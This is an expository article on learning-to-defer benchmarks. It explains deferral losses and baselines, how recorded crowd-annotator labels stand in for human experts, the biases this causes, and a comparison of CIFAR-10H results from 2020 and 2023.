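# Deferral benchmarks built from real annotator labels

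## Learning to defer and how its gain is measured

Learning to defer is a machine learning method for dividing a classification task between a model and a person. For each case, the system either answers by itself or passes the case to a human, whose answer then counts as the system's. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named the method in *Predict Responsibly*. Researchers usually intend it for medical diagnosis or content moderation, where a model can handle many cases but not all of them. Training such a system requires the correct answers and a record of the human's answers. Some researchers take that record from human judgments in existing datasets, and others simulate the human with a rule.

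### The classifier, the rejector and the human

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, give the example of a system that works with a radiologist to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The *classifier* labels the image "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The *rejector* uses the same image to decide whether the classifier's answer or the radiologist's counts. The *target*, the answer treated as correct, could be the consensus of three or more other radiologists, so that the radiologist on the team doesn't help set the standard. The rejector has to decide from the image alone, before the radiologist has looked at it. The radiologist may have more information, such as the patient's medical records, which the model may never see (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022, *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*).

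Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for the target, $h(x)$ for the classifier's answer and $m$ for the radiologist's. The rejector's output $r(x)$ is 0 when the classifier answers and 1 when the case goes to the human. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the 0-1 system loss as

$$L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\big],$$

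where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Only one of the two terms can be non-zero on any case, and it adds an error if whoever answered was wrong. *System accuracy* is one minus this loss. It leaves out how much of the radiologist's time the system used, which is why papers often report *coverage* next to it: the share of cases that the classifier answers itself.

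The best possible rule is short. Mozannar and Sontag show that the system loss is smallest when the rejector defers exactly if

$$\Pr(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_{k}\,\Pr(y=k\mid x).$$

The left side is the human's chance of being right on this image, and the right side is the chance that the best answer available from the image alone is right. If the classifier has a 70% chance of being right on an X-ray, the case should go to a radiologist with a 75% chance but stay with the classifier if the radiologist's chance is 60%. The classifier's uncertainty alone is therefore not enough reason to defer. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detector that performs badly on non-pigmented melanomas and works with a doctor who performs even worse on them, so deferring those cases would add errors.

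### When the classifier should know about the human

The derivation of the rule shows that if the classifier can be any function, the best classifier for the team is also the best classifier working alone. On the cases it keeps, it should give the most probable answer, and the human doesn't affect which answer that is. Only the rejector needs to take the human into account. *Team training*, which means training the classifier with a loss that accounts for where the human is right or wrong, can therefore help only when the classifier can't be as good as possible everywhere, in practice because the model is too small or there is too little data.

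Mozannar and Sontag construct a case where training the classifier to complement the human helps a lot. The data fall into two groups, and the classifier can only draw a straight boundary. Such a boundary fits the smaller group well but can't separate the classes in the larger one, which the human labels perfectly. A classifier trained for its own accuracy compromises between the groups and will probably fit neither. The team does better when the classifier ignores the larger group and a rejector sends that group to the human. Evaluated alone, this classifier could look poor because it fails on most of the data.

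Charusaie and colleagues bound how much system accuracy separate training can lose relative to joint training on two-class tasks. Their bounds depend on the VC dimension $d$ of the set of classifiers on offer, which is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. For any choice of model, there is some combination of data and human on which separate training loses at least $1/(d+1)$. That is 10 points if $d=9$, and a tenth of a point if $d=999$. With the most favourable choice of models, the worst loss is at most the rejector's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. This upper limit rules nothing out when the two dimensions are equal, because it is then 1. Both bounds concern worst cases with unlimited data, so neither predicts the gain on a given dataset. But both shrink as the classifier's VC dimension grows, which suggests that joint training matters more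 for simpler classifiers. Experiments agree, as Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) found in *Learning to Complement Humans* that joint training helped most when the networks were small.

### The losses used for team training

Researchers minimise a smoother stand-in for the 0-1 system loss, called a *surrogate loss*. The 0-1 loss counts errors, so it has no useful gradient, and minimising it directly is computationally hard. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, even when some linear classifier and linear rejector together make no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear pair whose error is below one half by any fixed margin, unless NP = RP (which few computer scientists believe).

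The two main surrogates share a design. The network outputs one score for each possible answer plus one extra score for deferral, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Let $p_y$ be the probability on the target and $p_\perp$ the probability on deferral. The system defers when deferral has the highest score. The cross-entropy surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag is then

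$$L_{CE}=-\log p_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp ,$$

and the "realizable surrogate" of Mozannar and colleagues is

$$L_{RS}=-2\log\big(p_y+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,p_\perp\big).$$

When the human is wrong, both losses reduce to ordinary training. The terms with $p_\perp$ in the numerator vanish, and the loss falls only as the network puts more probability on the target. When the human is right, $L_{CE}$ has separate terms for the probability of the target and the probability of deferral. These compete for the same total of 1, so the minimum is an even split, and a network that defers confidently still incurs a loss for not fitting the target. $L_{RS}$ adds the two probabilities before taking the logarithm, so raising either one lowers the loss. Once the network defers confidently, there is almost no pressure to get the answer right as well.

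Some numbers for an X-ray whose target is "pneumonia", with natural logarithms:

| Probabilities (pneumonia / no pneumonia / defer) | $L_{CE}$, human right | $L_{RS}$, human right | $L_{CE}$, human wrong | $L_{RS}$, human wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 4.63 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.98 | 4.63 | 0.02 | 4.61 | 9.21 |
| 0.495 / 0.01 / 0.495 | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 1.41 |

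A small network trained with $L_{CE}$ uses part of its capacity on cases that the radiologist would have handled anyway. $L_{RS}$ frees that capacity, but the classifier may end up with high error over a large part of the data, and it learns little from the cases it defers. Both papers therefore add a setting $\alpha$, tuned on held-out data. In $L_{CE}$, $\alpha$ multiplies the target term on cases where the human is right, so a value below 1 pushes towards a division of labour. For $L_{RS}$, $\alpha$ is the weight on that loss in a mixture with the classifier's ordinary cross-entropy loss, so lowering it has the opposite effect and pushes back towards separate training.

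Two other losses appear in most comparisons. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) proposed the one-vs-all loss in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*. It replaces the softmax with a separate yes/no classifier for each answer and another for whether the human is right. The mixture-of-experts loss, which goes back to Madras and colleagues, adds the classifier's loss and the human's loss, each weighted by the probability that the rejector assigns the case to that party.

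Verma and Nalisnick proposed the one-vs-all loss to fix a specific fault in $L_{CE}$. At the minimum of $L_{CE}$, the human's chance of being right equals $p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$, but this ratio exceeds 1 when the network puts more than half its probability on deferral. This happened on 39.4% of test images in one of their simulations. The decision to defer may still be sound in those cases, but the system's stated confidence in the human is useless. The one-vs-all loss estimates the human's chance of being right directly and keeps it between 0 and 1.

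Much of the theory concerns which surrogates lead to the right system in principle. A loss is *Bayes-consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions yields the best rule above. It is *realizable-consistent* if, whenever the available models include a pair with no errors, minimising the loss finds such a pair. $L_{CE}$ and the one-vs-all loss are Bayes-consistent but not realizable-consistent. The mixture-of-experts loss is realizable-consistent but not Bayes-consistent, and Mozannar and Sontag saw it fail in practice: the classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the human's stayed constant, so the system learned never to defer. The researchers who introduced $L_{RS}$ proved that it is realizable-consistent but left open whether it is Bayes-consistent. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved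 that it is when the cost of deferring is the human's error, and *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) treats the question as settled. These proofs don't guarantee an advantage on real data, because they assume exact minimisation with unlimited data. The tuned versions of $L_{CE}$ and $L_{RS}$ also lose their respective guarantees unless the tuning selects $\alpha=1$.

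### The separately trained baselines

An alternative is to train the classifier for its own accuracy and add a deferral rule afterwards. Mozannar and colleagues give recipes for the two common ways to do this.

*Selective prediction* uses only the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The researcher picks the threshold that gives the highest system accuracy on held-out data, and the system defers every case whose confidence falls below it. The human's accuracy affects only the choice of threshold. This loses nothing if the human is equally reliable on every case, because Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer to a human with constant loss reduces to the older problem of rejecting uncertain cases at a fixed penalty. Selective prediction goes wrong on cases like the non-pigmented melanomas, where the classifier and the human are both weak.

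*Confidence comparison* adds a second model that learns to predict whether the human will be right on a given case. The system defers when the human's predicted chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) proposed the idea in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, arguing that human and algorithmic error should be estimated case by case. The method applies the best possible deferral rule, using estimates in place of the true probabilities. It cannot shift the classifier's errors toward cases the human handles well.

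Separate training still has practical advantages. The classifier can learn from every case with a known target, including those the human never labelled, whereas plain team training needs both the target and the human's answer for each case. Charusaie and colleagues show that this can favour separate training when human answers are scarce and the model is rich enough to contain the best classifier. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes that adding a deferral rule afterwards avoids retraining a large pretrained model. On the other side, Mozannar and Sontag argue that confidence comparison suffers when there are few cases because it has to fit two networks, whereas team training fits one. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many of the cases have a human answer.

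### Two quantities called gain

Suppose a radiologist labels 80% of 1,000 X-rays correctly and a classifier labels 85% correctly. With a confidence threshold, the classifier keeps 800 images and labels 740 of them correctly. The radiologist labels 160 of the other 200 correctly, while the classifier would have labeled 110 correctly. The system's accuracy is 90% at a coverage (the share of images the classifier keeps) of 80%. Training the classifier to work with the radiologist raises the system's accuracy to 91% on the same images.

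A jointly trained human-classifier team that scores 91 gains 6 points over the better of the human and the classifier alone (85), and 1 point over the separately trained baseline (90). Papers report both gains, which are legitimate answers to different questions. The 6-point gain is what a hospital would get from pairing the model with a radiologist. But 5 of those points come from having a deferral rule, which a threshold on an ordinary classifier provides without team training.

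Raghu and colleagues give a real example of the larger comparison. On photographs of the retina, doctors erred on roughly 5.5% of cases, the algorithm on 4%, and a combination of the two on about 3.5%. They kept the classifier fixed, so the half-point improvement over the algorithm alone does not show whether team training helps. Some of that improvement also came from giving the remaining cases to more doctors.

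The score for "the classifier alone" also has to come from a classifier trained to work alone. A team-trained classifier may be weak on its own, because its training lets it do poorly on cases that the human handles well. If the team-trained classifier in the example scored 75% alone, the better solo score would be the radiologist's 80%, and the same 91% system would show a gain of 11 points.

From here on, *gain from team training* means the second quantity, the system accuracy of the team-trained system minus that of the best separately trained baseline, in percentage points. It can be negative. The comparison uses the best baseline because a weaker one would inflate the gain. If confidence comparison had reached 90.5% on the X-rays, the gain would be half a point.

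Not every paper reports in these units. Wilder and colleagues make the right comparison, between joint and separate training, but they report the percentage reduction in a total loss that includes a penalty for each query to the human. If the number of queries stays the same, a 10% reduction in a total loss of 0.10 raises accuracy by at most one point. The accuracy gain is smaller if the jointly trained system also queries the human less often, because part of the reduction then comes from fewer penalties.

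## How recorded labels are turned into a human expert

An ordinary classification dataset has one label per case, which serves as the target $y$. Learning to defer also needs $m$, the human's answer to the same case. Some datasets keep each annotator's individual judgments, and researchers use one of these as $m$, the answer the human would have given if the system had deferred. A stand-in built this way is called a *recorded-label expert*. The same judgments can produce quite different experts, depending on how the researcher chooses $y$ and $m$.

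### From votes to a test score

The raw material is a table of votes, with one row per case and one column per person. Most cells are usually empty, since few people label a whole dataset. Researchers often reduce the table to counts, so that the row for a photograph becomes, say, "46 cat, 5 dog". Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, write the share of votes for class $k$ as

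$$P(y=k\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[m_j=k],$$

where $M$ people voted and $m_j$ is person $j$'s answer. The counts show how much people disagree, but not who gave which answer. They also hide each person's doubts. In an example from Collins and colleagues, everybody is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another. They all vote for the first class, and its share of the votes comes out as 100%.

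Mozannar and colleagues tested differentiable triage, a method that takes as input the human's probability for each possible answer. They had only single answers to give it, and they attribute its poor results to the missing probabilities.

The next step is to take a human answer $m$ and a target $y$ for each case $x$, which turns the table into a list of triples $(x, m, y)$. Mozannar and colleagues split the triples at random into 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test data, and repeat the experiment on five different splits. The split is by case, so one person's votes can end up in all three parts.

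The two main surrogate losses use the human's answer only through $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$, so which wrong answer the person gave doesn't affect training. The validation cases help set the deferral threshold. If the human's time is limited, the researcher can pick the threshold that defers the desired share of these cases instead of the one with the highest system accuracy, as Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues describe in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2025).

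When the rejector defers case $i$ at test time, the program looks up the stored answer $m_i$ instead of asking a person, and scores it against the target $y_i$. The researcher can also look up $m_i$ for the cases that the classifier kept, which isn't possible in a working system, where Palomba and colleagues assume that human answers exist only for deferred cases. They define the effect of deferring a case as $\mathbb{1}[m_i=y_i]-\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)=y_i]$, which is 1 if only the human is right, −1 if only the classifier is right and 0 otherwise. Because every case has a stored answer, the researcher can compute this effect for all of them, and can calculate the system's accuracy at any coverage from a single set of votes.

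Researchers usually draw such a curve by ranking all the test cases by deferral score and then moving the threshold. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) object in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* that a working system has to decide on each case before it has seen the others.

The test sets can be small. Holding out 20% of CIFAR-10H, which has crowd labels for 10,000 photographs, gives 2,000 test images. ImageNet-16H, which has crowd labels for noisier photographs, leaves about 240 test images at each noise level, so one answer changes system accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. Repeating the test on five random splits helps somewhat, but the splits reuse the same images and votes.

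### Choosing the target and the person

Mozannar and colleagues sort their real datasets into two kinds. For hate-speech tweets and chest X-rays, the human is a "random annotator". Several people labelled each case, the target is their consensus, and the human's answer is one of their labels, picked at random. For CIFAR-10H, ImageNet-16H and COMPASS (a set of predictions about whether defendants will reoffend), the human's answer is a "separate human annotation" that was not used to set the target.

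The researcher also has to decide whose answers to use. Mozannar and Sontag built an *average annotator* from the CIFAR-10H counts by drawing an answer for each image at random, in proportion to the votes. An image with 46 votes for "cat" and 5 for "dog" gets the answer "cat" about 90% of the time. This expert was right on 95.22% of images, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points over 100 runs. That spread is a poor measure of how much the annotators differ, because with 10,000 independent draws at this accuracy, chance alone gives a standard deviation of up to 0.21 points regardless of those differences.

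Another option is to use one named individual throughout. *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* (2022) trains a classifier together with an allocation system that passes each case to the classifier or to a particular expert. One of its datasets has readings from several radiologists. Nguyen and colleagues use the three annotators of Chaoyang (tissue images) and the eight of MiceBone (microscope images). In these experiments, the system can learn that one person is better than another at some kinds of cases.

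Keeping each annotator's labels separate also preserves the order of their answers. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, found nine CIFAR-10H annotators who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session. That is only nine of more than 2,500 annotators, and some of the declines could be due to chance. Mou and colleagues simulated experts that follow the accuracy curves of three real annotators instead of replaying the recorded labels, which let them train on images that CIFAR-10H doesn't cover.

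Researchers can also pool annotators into groups. The CIFAR-10H experiment in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) has three groups, and each answers with a random draw from its members' labels. Large groups from the same crowd probably have similar strengths, so the experiment adds specialities by rule, which makes these *hybrid experts*. It adds noise to each group's answers on six of the ten classes and leaves the group knowledgeable about the other four. The groups are then between 43% and 45% accurate. An expert who is right 95% of the time on four classes and guesses on the other six would score 44%, so most of these experts' errors probably come from the added noise.

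### When the human's own vote is in the target

The "random annotator" setup has a problem: the answer under test may be one of the votes that set the target.

Suppose three people independently answer a yes-no question, and each has an 80% chance of being right. All three give the same answer in $0.8^3+0.2^3=52\%$ of cases, and then a randomly chosen member always agrees with the majority. In the other 48% of cases the vote is two to one, and a random member is on the winning side two times out of three. The expected agreement is

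$$0.52+0.48\times\tfrac{2}{3}=84\%.$$

The benchmark would therefore report an accuracy of 84% for a person who is right 80% of the time.

The same person can instead be scored against the majority vote of three other people who are equally accurate. That majority is right 89.6% of the time. The person agrees with it when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in $0.8\times0.896+0.2\times0.104=73.8\%$ of cases. The person's own vote no longer raises the score, but the score is now too low because the person is marked wrong whenever they are right and the majority is wrong.

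The size of the error depends on how hard the case is:

| Each person's chance of being right | Agreement with a majority of three that includes them | Agreement with a majority of three others |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 84% | 73.8% |
| 95% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

The first row matters most for deferral. If all three annotators are guessing, no classifier can predict the majority label from the image more than half the time. But the recorded human agrees with the majority 75% of the time, because their guess is one of the three votes. A rejector trained on this data should therefore defer such cases. The system then scores 25 points higher on them than the classifier alone, even though the human is only guessing.

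This bias makes deferral look more useful than it is. It doesn't necessarily inflate the gain from team training, since the separately trained baseline defers to the same human and benefits from the bias too.

More votes per case reduce the bias. If five people are each right 80% of the time, each agrees with the group's majority in 81.4% of cases and with the majority of five other such people in 76.5%. With about 50 votes, as in CIFAR-10H, both figures would be very close to 80%. Another remedy is to remove the person's vote before computing the majority, but with only three votes, the remaining two people disagree in 32% of cases, leaving no majority.

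These figures assume that people make mistakes independently. People who misread the same images will agree more often, so even a separate panel can make a person look more accurate than they are. The cleanest target comes from a source other than human votes on the same image, such as a later test result.

### What an average annotator leaves out

Picking the human's answer at random from many people has a different cost. Take two annotators, each perfect on half of the classes and right 50% of the time on the other half, and a classifier that is right 80% of the time on everything:

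| | First half of the classes | Second half of the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 100% | 50% |
| Annotator B | 50% | 100% |
| Average of A and B | 75% | 75% |
| Classifier | 80% | 80% |

If the system can defer to A and B individually, it can send the first half to A and the second half to B, and system accuracy reaches 100%. If only A is available, it sends A the first half and lets the classifier answer the rest, which gives 90%. If it has only the average annotator, it should never defer, because the annotator's 75% accuracy is below the classifier's 80% on both halves. System accuracy then stays at 80%, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that deferring to these people wouldn't help.

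Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, give the general rule for several people. Let $\alpha_j(x)$ be person $j$'s chance of being right on case $x$. The best system compares the classifier with whoever has the highest $\alpha_j(x)$. For an average annotator made from $J$ people who are equally likely to have voted, the human's chance of being right is the mean instead, and

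$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\alpha_j(x)\;\leq\;\max_j\,\alpha_j(x).$$

The two sides are equal only if everyone is equally reliable on that case. The difference can be large with real annotators, even without specialities. For Chaoyang, Nguyen and colleagues report accuracies of 91%, 87% and 99% for the three annotators. A label drawn at random from the three would be right about 92% of the time, nearly 7 points below the best annotator's accuracy.

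Averaging preserves difficulties that people share. Mozannar and Sontag's average annotator was right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses, so a system could still learn that cats are harder for humans. It can't learn from this expert that a particular person is good at cats.

### Keeping individuals apart

To model a specific annotator, the system needs enough of their labels to learn where they are most accurate. CIFAR-10H has 200 labels per annotator, or about 20 for each of its ten classes. If a person's true accuracy on a class is 95%, an estimate from 20 labels has a standard error of nearly 5 points. That isn't much smaller than the 7-point accuracy gap between cats and horses, so it would be hard to tell a real speciality from luck.

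The annotators also need to have labelled the same cases. If A and B saw different images, A may have scored higher only because A's images were easier. Testing a system that can choose between A and B also requires both of their answers for every test image, because otherwise the system will sometimes defer to a person who never saw the image. Two CIFAR-10H annotators who each labelled a random 200 of the 10,000 images would have only four images in common on average.

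*dopanim* (2024) comes much closer to providing the data needed to treat named individuals as experts. It has about 15,750 photographs of animals from 15 easily confused classes, about 10,500 of them labelled by human annotators. Twenty people gave over 52,000 labels, an average of about 2,600 per person and five per image. The number per person varies widely, with a standard deviation of 1,255. A person with the average number of labels, spread evenly across classes, has about 170 per class, and the standard error of their accuracy on one class is under 4 percentage points. Two annotators have labelled about 550 of the same images on average.

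The task is also hard enough for deferral to be interesting. The annotators are right on 67.3% of their labels, while a majority vote is right on 80.7% of the images. An average annotator built from this data would be right 67.3% of the time, because the system asks one random person rather than taking a vote. Researchers can use the images' ground-truth labels as the target instead of the majority vote, which is wrong on almost a fifth of the images.

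*dopanim* appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, but no deferral paper seems to have used it yet. Each image has labels from only five of the twenty annotators, so a system that deferred to one of the twenty at random would have a recorded label to use only about a quarter of the time. An experiment could restrict the choice to the five people who labelled the image, or it could use a single annotator and only the images that person labelled. For a typical annotator, the second option would leave about 520 test images after a 70-10-20 split.

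The dataset also comes in smaller versions, some of which would be misleading in a deferral benchmark. The "worst" versions, meant for testing whether a classifier can learn from bad labels, keep the false labels for an image whenever there are any, which makes the annotators look less accurate than they were. The "random" versions avoid this, but the one with a single label per image leaves only 524 labels per annotator and no images labeled by more than one annotator.

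### Training with missing labels

Standard methods for deferring to several people assume that everyone labelled every training case. Even in *dopanim*, about three quarters of those labels are missing.

When some cases lack human answers, the simplest approach is to use only the answers that exist. Mozannar and Sontag did this for confidence comparison, training its model of the human on only the small set of cases that had human answers. Other methods fill in the missing answers, which requires an assumption about how a person would have responded to a case they never saw.

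Montreuil and colleagues sample 5, 10 or 20 individual CIFAR-10H annotators and fill in the images that each person didn't label with a smoothed estimate for the class. With 200 labels per person and 10,000 images, about 98% of each expert's answers come from this rule. The estimate may capture a person's weakness on cats, but it can't show which cats they find difficult. Filling in training labels is less risky than filling in test labels, because real test labels would reveal whether bad guesses in training had made the system worse. If the test labels come from the same rule, the score mostly measures how well the system has learned the rule.

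*Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (2023) also uses the content of the image. A model first learns from a small number of labels what a particular person can do, and predicts their answers on the remaining cases. An ordinary deferral method then trains on the completed data. On average, the resulting systems reached 98.96% of the accuracy they had with complete human labels. For a system that is 90% accurate with complete labels, that means a loss of 0.9 points, and a gain from team training can easily be smaller than that.

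Errors from the first stage carry over to the second. Nguyen and colleagues therefore fill in the answers while they train the deferral system, with an algorithm called *expectation-maximisation*. They train one model per person to predict that person's answers, and a gating model to choose between the people and the classifier. Training alternates between two steps:

- In the E-step, the algorithm uses the current models to estimate a probability for each possible missing answer, along with the probability that each person or the classifier should handle the case.
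- In the M-step, it retrains the models on the recorded answers together with these estimates.

The E-step also uses the target, and it raises the probability that a person's missing answer was correct, especially if the system is likely to choose that person for the case. This could make someone look more accurate than they are on cases they never labelled, although the answers they did give limit this effect.

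To test this, Nguyen and colleagues started with complete sets of labels and deleted some at random. Their score is the area under the curve of system accuracy against coverage, multiplied by 100, so it roughly averages accuracy over all levels of coverage. They compared their method with a naive one that only chooses among people who labelled the case, and with two-stage methods that first predict the missing labels. FixMatch is one of these:

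| Experts | All labels | Naive, 70% missing | FixMatch, 70% missing | Expectation-maximisation, 70% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two simulated experts | 75.38 | 67.68 | 66.52 | 71.19 |
| Chaoyang, two annotators | 89.49 | 87.09 | 86.92 | 88.41 |
| MiceBone, eight annotators | 79.58 | 81.31 | 82.55 | 83.10 |

Expectation-maximisation had the highest score on all three datasets when 70% of the labels were missing. In the first row, filling in labels with FixMatch did worse than ignoring the gaps. FixMatch relies on similar images getting similar answers, but the simulated experts make random mistakes on half of the class groups, so two very similar images can get different answers. On MiceBone, where the labels come from people, FixMatch did better than the naive method.

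On MiceBone, every method scored higher with 70% of the labels missing than with complete labels, even though deleting labels can't add information about the annotators. Nguyen and colleagues explain that some annotators performed differently on the training and test images. With complete labels, the naive system picks the annotator who did best in training, but that person did less well on the test. With most labels missing, a different annotator looks best and happens to do better on the test. This kind of accident is likely with eight annotators of similar accuracy (about 80% to 85%), so small differences between methods on this dataset don't mean much.

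Using a separate model for each person also takes more computation as the number of people grows. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses a single model for everyone. The model summarises a few examples from a person as a vector, where each example contains an image, the target and the person's answer. Given this vector and a new image, it predicts whether the person would be right. If it predicts they would be, it fills in the target as their answer. Otherwise, it fills in a random wrong answer. The same vector lets the system adapt to someone who wasn't in the training data.

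Ramgolam and colleagues report that systems trained on these labels quickly approach the accuracy they would have with all the true expert labels, sometimes from as few as 20 labels per expert. But they tested the method only on simulated experts. On the ten-class datasets, each expert is always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two, so two examples from each class are enough to show which classes the expert gets wrong. A person who recognises most cats but misses the blurred ones would require many more labels.

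## CIFAR-10H: everyday objects labelled by crowd workers

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-10H adds about 51 human labels to each of its 10,000 test images. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected these labels for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, to train classifiers on the full spread of human answers to an image and test whether this improved their performance on unfamiliar images. Deferral researchers later reused the labels as a record of what a human would have answered.

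### The collection

Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and people disagree more about low-resolution images. People rarely mislabel sharp photographs of clearly different objects, so 50 votes on such a photograph would usually be the same. The test set was also small enough to label completely.

The researchers recruited 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. After a short training phase, each person sorted 200 images, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture. The researchers told participants to work quickly and accurately but set no time limit. The task took 15 minutes on average and paid $1.50.

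Every 20 trials, an obvious image served as an attention check. The researchers removed 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these checks right. The other 2,557 people gave 200 answers each, for a total of 511,400 labels in the dataset. Each image has between 47 and 63 labels.

Deferral papers use CIFAR-10's original label as the target, so a worker's own vote doesn't help set the answer they are scored against. But the original labels also come from people, and a worker who disagrees with the target on a very blurred image may be right.

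### Few labels per person and little room for improvement

Each worker labelled 2% of the images. A random test set of 2,000 images therefore contains about 40 that a given worker labelled, and a single answer changes that worker's measured accuracy by 2.5 points. Workers were right about 95% of the time, so a typical worker made only about ten mistakes, spread over ten classes. These are too few mistakes to learn where one person goes wrong, so most experiments use an average annotator instead.

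Mozannar and Sontag report the average annotator's accuracy for each class, and the lowest is 90.5%, for deer. The annotator is right on 95.22% of images overall, so a system that always defers scores about 95.2%. A classifier, a deferral rule and team training can together add at most 4.8 points.

The best human-classifier team in Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10H experiment scored 96.29%, but a good classifier can do about as well alone. The type of network they used, a WideResNet, can reach 96.2% on CIFAR-10 with careful tuning and data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. They deliberately used a smaller version without augmentation, which reached 90.47%. This was reasonable, because they wanted to compare deferral methods on a fixed model rather than set a record.

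### The 2020 experiment

Mozannar and Sontag assumed that human answers are expensive, so that only some of the training images have them. They split the 10,000 CIFAR-10H images in half at random. One half supplied 5,000 training images with an answer from the average annotator, and the other half was the test set. The 50,000 images of the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set supplied targets but no human answers. They repeated this with ten random splits and compared three methods:

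- **$L_{CE}$ with imputation.** A first model learns from the 5,000 images to predict whether the human will be wrong. Its predictions fill in the missing human answers on the other 50,000 images, and a network then trains with the cross-entropy surrogate $L_{CE}$ on all 55,000.
- **$L_{CE}$ in two steps.** The network first trains on the 50,000 images without human answers, and then learns to defer from the 5,000 that have them.
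- **Confidence comparison.** A classifier trains on the 50,000 images, and a separate model of the human trains on the 5,000.

| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier accuracy on the images it kept | Human accuracy on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{CE}$ with imputation | 96.29 ± 0.25 | 51.67 ± 1.46 | 99.2 ± 0.08 | 93.18 ± 0.48 |
| $L_{CE}$ in two steps | 96.03 ± 0.21 | 60.81 ± 0.87 | 98.11 ± 0.22 | 92.77 ± 0.58 |
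| Confidence comparison | 95.09 ± 0.40 | 79.48 ± 5.93 | 96.09 ± 0.42 | 90.94 ± 1.34 |

The better $L_{CE}$ system beat confidence comparison by 1.2 points, a difference too large for the choice of split to explain. Imputation contributed little, as the two-step version came within 0.3 points.

However, the confidence-comparison baseline was weak, scoring slightly below the average annotator alone. The table implies that the annotator, who was right on 95.22% of all images and 90.94% of the deferred ones, would have been right on about 96.3% of the images the classifier kept. The classifier was right on 96.1% of those, so keeping them did not improve accuracy. A likely cause is overconfidence. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mozannar and Sontag trained the network until it fitted its training images perfectly, which tends to make a network's predicted probabilities too high. They corrected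 the baselines' probabilities in their chest X-ray experiments but describe no such correction for CIFAR-10H.

The baselines did not include selective prediction, which would probably have done better than confidence comparison here. Selective prediction can use a threshold that defers every image, which scores about 95.2%, so a threshold tuned on enough held-out images should do at least about that well. The gain from team training in this experiment is therefore probably no more than 1.1 points and could be much smaller.

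The $L_{CE}$ system may have behaved much like selective prediction. Let $\eta_k$ be the probability that $k$ is the target and $q$ the probability that the human is right. At the minimum of $L_{CE}$, the network gives answer $k$ the probability $\eta_k/(1+q)$ and deferral the probability $q/(1+q)$, so it keeps an image only if the largest $\eta_k$ is greater than $q$. The model that filled in the missing answers had only about 240 human mistakes to learn from and had to output "right" or "wrong" rather than a probability, so it probably marked the human as right on nearly every image. In that case $q$ is close to 1, and the network keeps only images it is almost certain about. The results are consistent with this, since the system kept about half the images and got 99.2% of them right.

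The extra accuracy also took more of the human's time. On 5,000 test images, $L_{CE}$ with imputation deferred about 2,420 and confidence comparison about 1,030. With $L_{CE}$, the system made 60 fewer errors but used roughly 1,390 more human answers, or about 23 per error avoided. These figures don't show whether $L_{CE}$ would still be more accurate at equal coverage.

### The 2023 benchmark and the reversal

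Three years later, Mozannar, Sontag and colleagues tested the same loss on the same dataset and got the opposite ranking. Confidence comparison scored 96.8% and $L_{CE}$ scored 96.0%. Their new loss, the realizable surrogate $L_{RS}$, scored 96.9%.

The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | 2020 experiment | 2023 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet, trained from scratch | WideResNet, pretrained |
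| Training images with a human answer | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Training images without one | 50,000 | none |
| Validation images | none described | 1,000 |
| Test images per split | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Random splits | 10 | 5 |
| Setting $\alpha$ in $L_{CE}$ | 1 | tuned on validation images |
| $L_{CE}$ | 96.3% (with imputation) | 96.0% |
| Confidence comparison | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Selective prediction | not tested | 96.6% |
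| $L_{RS}$ | not tested | 96.9% |

$L_{CE}$ scored about the same both times. Confidence comparison improved by 1.7 points, so the reversal comes mostly from a better baseline.

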